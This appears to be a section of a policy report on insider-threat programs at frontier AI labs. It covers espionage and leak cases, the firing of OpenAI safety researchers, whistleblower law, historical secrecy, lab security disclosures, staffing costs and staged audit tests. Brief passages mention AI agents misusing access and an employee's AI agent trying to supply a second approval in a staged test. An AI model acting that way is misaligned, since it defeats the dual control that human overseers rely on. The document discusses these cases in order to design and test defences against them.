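Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge because he was warning about espionage, which an insider risk program should prevent. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of its technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the police, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI later said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company.

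Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and gave it to some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said HR had formally warned him for sending the memo to the board and had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

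OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and denied that they led to his departure, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). She also disputed his later claims about the company's work. No independent body has published a finding, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

### The phones and the Signal chats

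The same problem returned in 2026. On September 1, the news site The Information reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, the security staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired all three on October 1.

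OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

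The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about a safety proposal. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt's help. He said OpenAI had put nothing in writing and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

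Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of leaking by itself, because many honest researchers may use them too. Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI said that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and it hadn't. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Promptly removing old permissions protects a lab's secrets and also protects honest employees from such accusations.

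The dismissals did harm, whatever evidence OpenAI had for them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

Clearer rules would help both labs and their employees. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. Employees can follow a rule like that without guessing what they may share. A lab that dismisses someone for breaking it should state in writing what information the person disclosed and to whom, even if it doesn't publish the statement.

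### What the law protects

California's frontier AI law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the lab with the power to act on the report. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

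An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to a government agency or a supervisor. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. American securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

These laws don't clearly protect a researcher who takes a concern to a nonprofit such as METR. They also may not protect a researcher who reports weak security, which often isn't illegal. To be protected today, someone in Aschenbrenner's position might have to show that the weakness created a catastrophic risk or broke a commitment in the lab's published safety framework.

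Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection in their second level of measures, one level before they call for a full insider threat program. This order is right because people who trust an internal channel have less reason to leak, and a lab that starts monitoring its staff before it has such a channel will struggle to convince them that it isn't looking for critics.

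### Suspicion by origin

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American, worked on weapons simulations at Los Alamos. In the 1990s US officials concluded that China had obtained secrets about the W-88 nuclear warhead, and investigators made Lee their main suspect. The laboratory fired him in March 1999. That December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but they never charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

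In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the rest. Judge James Parker apologized to him for the conditions of his detention. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

Lee had done something seriously wrong by moving large weapons files to an unsecured network and copying them to tapes, some of which investigators never found. But a later Justice Department review criticized the investigators for settling on him too early and neglecting other possible sources of the leak. An alarm for classified files on an unsecured network could have exposed his copying years earlier, regardless of where he was born. Two associations of Asian American academics called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories in response to the case.

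The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, repeated some of these mistakes on a larger scale. It targeted economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese ties on grant forms. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the others were abroad and had never faced trial, so the low conviction rate doesn't mean most were innocent. Still, prosecutors dropped several cases against academics, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee.

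In a paper published in 2023, Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues reported on a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, conducted in 2021 and 2022. 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The China Initiative can't explain all of these results, because frightened people may have been more likely to answer and the pandemic had brought hostility of its own. But publication records also showed more scientists of Chinese descent leaving American institutions after 2018.

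Such departures would hurt a lab more than a university, because a researcher who leaves in anger takes the lab's insights along. Suspicion also discourages some of the reports a lab most needs, because Chinese-born staff who are approached by a Chinese official may expect to become suspects if they report it.

### Research behind a fence

Los Alamos shows that secrecy and research can coexist. The laboratory opened in April 1943 and tested the first atomic bomb 27 months later. Its secrecy was strict toward outsiders but much looser among its own scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb program, wanted strict compartments, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that its scientists be able to discuss each other's problems and held a weekly colloquium for them.

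The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that young soldiers who ran calculations for him at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing the purpose of their work. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They had also found better ways to organize the work, so knowing its purpose doesn't explain the whole improvement. Secrecy was also dangerous at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers purifying uranium didn't know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to send people to warn them.

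Openness within Los Alamos also helped a spy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. A lab that adopts Oppenheimer's compromise should expect the same weakness. It also can't recreate the wartime conditions, in which scientists had a common enemy and no rival laboratory offered them more money.

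Apple is a better example for a company. Scott Forstall, who led the iPhone's software, testified in 2012 that he had recruited engineers without telling them what they would build, then put them on a locked floor with badge readers and cameras. But Apple was developing a product whose purpose its leaders already knew. Its secrecy made it harder to recruit AI researchers, who build their reputations by publishing. In late 2016 Apple said it would let them publish.

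Chipmakers keep their manufacturing details secret while still letting engineers earn recognition and learn from outsiders. When TSMC presented its 2-nanometer process at a major engineering conference in December 2024, it described the gains in speed and power efficiency but not the recipes for achieving them. Rival chipmakers also pay for joint research at imec, a center in Belgium, on technologies years from production.

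Such arrangements protect a company less well when the publishable idea is the valuable secret, as it often is in AI. Secrecy can also slow later invention. Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War, and found that the orders reduced the number of later inventions that built on the secret ones. A lab that keeps its research secret should therefore expect to miss some of what outsiders would have added.

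### What causes each friction

If friction with a control would disappear in a lab with no rivals, it comes from competition. If it would disappear in a lab that could design its tools and customs from scratch, it comes from habit. If it would remain in both, it probably comes from research itself.

| Friction | Main cause | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful ideas come from unexpected people | Research | The lab, by choosing how many people may talk freely, at some risk |
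| Safety researchers need outside critics | Research | The lab, with written rules on what they may share |
| Tasks change often | Research, made worse by slow approvals | The lab, with quick temporary permissions |
| Everyone can open most code and messages | Habit | The lab |
| Staff fear reporting danger | Habit and weak legal protection | The lab and lawmakers |
| New hires need access immediately | Competition | The lab for most posts; rivals would have to agree on the rest |
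| Controls delay a release | Competition | A regulator that binds all the rivals |

OpenAI's reply to Reuters suggests that habit explains much of the broad access inside labs. If the company can keep its most sensitive work in separate repositories and still release new models, its research didn't require everyone to see that work. Labs have less excuse for delaying this kind of separation than for resisting compartments around early ideas.

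Competition is harder for one lab to escape. A rule that slowed every American lab by 5 percent wouldn't change their ranking among themselves, though it wouldn't apply to foreign rivals. Without such a rule, the most careful lab bears the full burden of its controls, while the public gets much of the benefit.

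## Putting a program together for an AI lab

Frontier labs have adopted some insider controls without a regulator forcing them to. Nearly everything the public knows about these controls comes from the labs.

### What the labs report

Anthropic has published the most about its security controls. *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement of its approach, describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to the most critical systems. An employee who needs access gives a coworker a business reason and gets temporary access. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced two-party authorization, limits on outgoing bandwidth, controls on the software that staff computers can run, and a formal procedure for changing its systems. It designed these measures to protect model weights from attackers without state backing.

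An earlier version of Anthropic's policy left out the insiders who could do the most damage. It promised to reduce "basic insider risk" but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", according to a passage an outside critic quotes in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. Employees counted as sophisticated if they had access to systems that process model weights or could request that access. The policy therefore covered an office worker who tried to break into the weight storage, but not the engineer who ran it. The February 2026 version is stricter. It adds protection against insider threats and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

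Anthropic set its next deadlines in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it updated in October 2026. By January 1, 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. By July 1, 2027, it wants to have hardened its internal systems against theft and tampering. It has also built small prototypes of isolated working environments to measure how much they slow people down. Early discussions had left Anthropic doubtful that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to a May 2026 note in its *Previous goals*.

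Anthropic leaves some details of its current protections out of the public roadmap so that attackers can't use them, but it gives the full version to every full-time employee, which would include any employee planning a theft. A lab should explain to all staff what it monitors and why, but only the people who run the controls need to know exactly what sets off an alarm.

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, according to NDTV. Thibault Sottiaux, an executive, now leads an effort to secure the company's internal systems. On November 3, 2026, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" with Cathedral Systems, the firm that says it got into Anthropic's Slack, and raised its top reward for reporting a security flaw to $172,000. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the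 announcement. Such rewards help a lab find software flaws, but they are unlikely to expose approvers who accept whatever their colleagues request.

Google DeepMind ties security to what a model can do. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly RAND's second security level for models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, the third for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and the fourth for models that could automate that research. RAND's second level doesn't cover insiders, so a model could give serious help with these weapons and still not require an insider risk program.

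The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include these three companies, has published shared guidance in an *Issue Brief*. For insider threats, the brief recommends requiring two or more administrators for critical tasks, giving staff only the access they need, keeping permission records current, logging activity, labeling sensitive data and training employees. Its list of insider measures doesn't include vetting, mandatory leave or a departure procedure.

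All of this is self-reported, and outsiders have checked little of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems that speed up research. For that review, METR saw unpublished evidence and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The report discusses the security of model weights in a separate section. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of these reports, including that section. No outsider appears to have published a test of any lab's insider controls. The closest are the assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's third level.

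### What the White House accord's auditor will examine

On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. In December the companies set deadlines of December 31 for hiring the auditor and January 31, 2027, for having minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

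The auditor probably won't examine insider controls unless a lab asks. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has the auditor assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These are controls on models, meant to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and to stop it from hacking into other systems. The December statement likewise describes the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety". An audit might therefore catch an AI agent that misuses its access, but a lab could pass without any rule about which employees may copy the weights.

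The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a lab can pick a lenient auditor and an easy test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs rules for his own profession. Both auditors have a commercial interest in the rules for such audits, but a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor does have an incentive to choose a lenient one.

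A lab can still use the arrangement for insider risk by writing insider controls into the auditor's contract and having the auditor report on them to the board committee.

### An invented lab of 3,000 people

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees. Sixty can access raw model weights, another 400 know the main training methods, and the remaining 2,540 have neither that access nor that knowledge.

| Group | What the lab fears most | Main controls | Where they come from |
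|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with access to weights | Someone copies a whole model | Dual control, weekly reconciliation of copies, deep vetting, mandatory leave for administrators | Banking, with vetting from defense |
| 400 who know the methods | Someone tells a rival or a spy how a method works | Compartments, moderate vetting, briefings on recruitment, exit interviews, voluntary paid leave | Chipmaking and defense, with paid leave from quantitative trading |
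| 2,540 others | Someone lets a thief in or comes across a secret | Basic checks, restricted files, prompt closing of accounts, an easy way to report odd approaches | The lightest version of each |

Banking controls suit the 60 people with access to the weights because the lab's computers can block an attempt to copy the weights. The 400 could reveal what they know in conversation, which the computers can't block, so they need the controls that chipmakers and defense contractors use.

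The largest group needs the least attention, but it still needs some. NDTV reports that a court filing alleges Alfozan, who worked on OpenAI's product team, used an internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Checking every product engineer's relatives wouldn't have prevented that search, but an AI tool that enforced the limits on access to executives' calendars and travel plans might have.

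### The steps in order

The lab starts with an inventory of every copy of the weights, every written record of a protected method, and every person, program, key and AI agent that can access either. It assigns each entry a named owner.

The inventory has to include contractors' access, because a lab can't guard a route it hasn't listed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April an outside tip revealed that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model but doesn't let anyone copy its weights. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic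 contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

Next, the lab reduces access. It removes rights that nobody has used for 90 days and gives researchers an interface for work that doesn't require the raw weights. Suppose staff make 120 requests a day to use the weights, and the interface can handle 90 of them, leaving 30 for a person to approve. If the lab introduced dual control first, approvers would have to review all 120.

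The lab could set stricter rules for the servers that store finished models, where few people need to experiment. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on any system with direct access to the most sensitive weights, so that only tested and digitally signed programs run there.

Dual control comes third. An approver from another team checks whether the reason makes sense, and a custodian who manages the weight storage checks the destination and the amount of data. Having them check different things makes it harder for each to rely on the other. Thiergart and colleagues also want a custodian to take part whenever two people authorize an operation on weights. If 20 employees share the work and the system picks them at random, each handles about three requests a day. Weekly reconciliation of copies starts at the same time.

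The fourth step is the departure procedure. It needs little new technology, and delaying it is risky because, at the 15 percent annual turnover assumed earlier, the lab will lose nine people from the group of 60 and 60 from the group of 400 during the program's first year. A parallel intake procedure for hires from rivals can start the same week.

Compartments take longer to set up because the lab has to divide its shared code and give its AI assistant a separate index for each compartment. The lab should begin with the few methods rivals would most want. If it tries to divide everything at once, researchers will spend months arguing about the boundaries of compartments that protect very little.

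Vetting comes sixth because the lab learns from the earlier steps who needs the deepest checks, and dual control offers some protection against people it hasn't yet checked. The lab should still vet new candidates for the 60 from the first day of the program, since refusing an applicant is much easier than removing a colleague.

Vetting existing staff is awkward because an engineer who has handled weights for four years may turn out to have a large debt that she never had to disclose. The lab should promise in advance that anyone who discloses a problem honestly will keep a job at the same pay, even if the job changes. Otherwise people will learn to hide their debts. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during vetting if other controls make up for the missing checks. The lab could let staff who are still being vetted work on the weights only with a vetted colleague present.

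Mandatory leave comes last because it needs trained replacements. If the lab has four critical systems and wants four administrators for each, it needs to cover two weeks of leave for each of those 16 people. By this stage, the replacements can use the inventory to see which programs should be running.

The first four steps might take three months and the whole sequence a year. A lab that stops after the fourth step will have done most of what it can to protect its weights but little to protect its insights.

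### What the program costs in staff time

These estimates assume that a full-time employee works 1,760 hours a year and that the lab handles requests on 250 days.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the inventory and reviewing access | Half of one engineer's time, plus 15 minutes a quarter for each of the 460 people with sensitive access or knowledge | 1,340 |
| Approving access to weights | 30 requests a day, 5 minutes for each of two approvers (5 hours a day) | 1,250 |
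| Reconciling copies | 4 hours a week | 208 |
| Handling departures | 4 hours for each of 450 leavers, plus 24 hours for each of the 69 from the two sensitive groups | 3,456 |
| Running compartments | Ten owners at 2 hours a week for 50 weeks, plus 1,600 access changes at 10 minutes each | 1,267 |
| Vetting | On average, 10 hours for each of the 60, 3 hours for each of the 400 and 1 hour for each of 450 new hires | 2,250 |
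| Covering mandatory leave | 24 hours of handover for each of 16 administrators | 384 |
| Looking into flags | 1 percent of the 460 each month, at 8 hours a flag | 440 |
| Briefing staff | 30 minutes for each employee | 1,500 |
| Answering reports from staff | One full-time officer | 1,760 |
| Total | | 13,855 |

The total equals about eight full-time employees, or 0.3 percent of the staff, not counting the work of setting up the program. Four engineers might need three months for the inventory, and six might need half a year to divide the code and rebuild the assistant. Vetting people for the first time would add 3,600 hours, at 20 hours for each of the 60 and 6 hours for each of the 400. Together, these setup tasks would take six people about a year.

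The table also omits the time researchers spend waiting, which could exceed everything in it. If each of the 30 daily requests takes 15 minutes to approve, researchers wait 1,875 hours a year, about as much as one person works. If each takes half a day, they wait 30,000 hours, the equivalent of 17 people. Even if researchers do other work while they wait, a lab that hires fewer approvers may easily lose more than it saves.

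The assumptions most likely to be wrong are the number of requests and the rate of false alarms. At 120 requests a day, approvals alone would take nearly three full-time people. If the monitoring software flagged 5 percent of the 460 each month, the lab would have 276 flags a year to investigate and need another full-time analyst.

### Five tests for an auditor

A lab can have good written rules that nobody follows, so the auditor should test the rules by trying to break them. The board committee and the lab's chief lawyer need to know about each test in advance. The people who run the controls should know that tests happen, but not when.

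| Test | The program passes if | The program fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A staged improper request | An approver refuses it and reports it the same day | Both approvers accept it, or one refuses it and tells nobody |
| A staged departure with marked files | The review finds the files within a week, and every old key stops working on the last day | The files leave unnoticed, or an account outlives the job |
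| A sample of approvals | Every copy has a specific reason, two independent approvers and the destination they approved | A copy has no approval, the reasons are vague, or an approver works for the requester |
| The age of unused access rights | Nobody holds a right to weights unused for 30 days, or a right to a compartment unused for 90 | Former staff still hold rights, or a forgotten script is all that uses them |
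| An appeal by a wrongly flagged employee | Someone outside the security team decides within ten working days and corrects the record | The investigator judges the appeal, her manager hears about the flag, or it affects her pay |

For the improper request, an employee with real access asks to copy a checkpoint to an unapproved server and gives a plausible reason. The file contains random numbers, so the lab loses nothing if the request succeeds. If an approver refuses, the employee should try again with a better story, as a thief would. In one version, the employee's own AI agent should try to give the second approval. In another, the request should arrive at three in the morning during a staged emergency.

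One refusal is weak evidence, but if approvers catch all 20 staged requests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 86 percent of requests like these. This lab handles 7,500 requests a year, so 20 tests add little to the approvers' work. Knowing that any request might be a test also gives them a reason to read each one.

For the departure test, a volunteer agrees to resign on paper. In the three weeks before giving notice, she sends 30 marked but harmless files to a personal account that the auditor controls. She should paste the text of some of them into new documents, as Ding did at Google. She also keeps one login key. A month after her supposed last day, she tries the key and asks a former colleague to send her a protected file. The auditor should tell the lab whether the colleague reported the request but not name the colleague, since the purpose is to test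 the procedure, not to punish someone for helping a friend.

To check approvals, the auditor must sample from the storage system's own log of copies, because the list of approved requests can't include a copy that nobody approved. If 2 percent of all copies are faulty, a sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one faulty case. The auditor should also check how long each approver had the request open, since an approver who regularly decides within two seconds isn't reading the requests.

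The easiest test is to list unused access rights, which the lab's computers can do in minutes. The auditor should also measure how long the lab takes to remove an access right when an employee asks it to. Jasmine Wang says she made such a request at OpenAI.

An appeal is the hardest test to stage fairly. A volunteer could send herself a large, harmless presentation before a trip, wait for the software to flag it and then contest the result. The auditor follows the case to see whether the lab tells her what it suspects and checks her explanation. Few real appeals may mean that the lab makes few mistakes, or that staff don't know they can appeal. The auditor can check whether staff know by asking 20 employees how they would appeal.

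The lab shouldn't publish the detailed results, because knowing that three in 20 staged requests succeeded would help a thief. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that labs send indicators of insider threats to regulators, mainly in confidence. The results of these five tests would suit such a report. The lab could still publish who ran the tests, how often, and whether the board committee has seen the results.

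### Keeping staff willing to report

The lab should open its reporting channel before it expands monitoring. The officer who runs the channel shouldn't belong to the security team or any research team. The officer should answer every report within a few days, even if only to say that a reported contact was harmless, because people who hear nothing back will stop reporting.

Employees also need to be able to report their own mistakes. A researcher who realizes she has pasted protected code into an outside chatbot will stay quiet if she expects to lose her job, and the lab may not find out for months. The lab should promise not to punish honest mistakes that employees report within a week. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate copying or confessions made after an inquiry has begun.

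Safety researchers need written rules on what they may tell outside evaluators and a named person who answers questions about unclear cases within a day. If that person misses the deadline, the question should go to the chief lawyer. The lab should also decide in advance whether it will ever ask to see an employee's personal phone, as OpenAI did, and what happens if the employee refuses.

If a manager wants to dismiss someone who has filed a report in the past year, an outside lawyer should first review the evidence. This will occasionally delay a justified dismissal by a few weeks, but the lab can suspend the person's access in the meantime, so the delay costs it little more than salary.

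The auditor should check whether false alarms fall disproportionately on any group. If foreign citizens make up 40 percent of the 460 people in the sensitive groups but 70 percent of those the lab flags and then clears, something is wrong. Perhaps an analyst treats foreign ties as suspicious, or the software flags calls made at hours when relatives abroad are awake. The lab should find and fix the cause.

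Once a year, an outside firm should run an anonymous survey asking staff whether they would report a strange approach from an outsider, a colleague's odd request or a safety concern. The board committee should see the answers alongside the number of reports staff made. If reports halve in the months after a controversial dismissal, the committee should assume that people are afraid to report until it has evidence of another cause.
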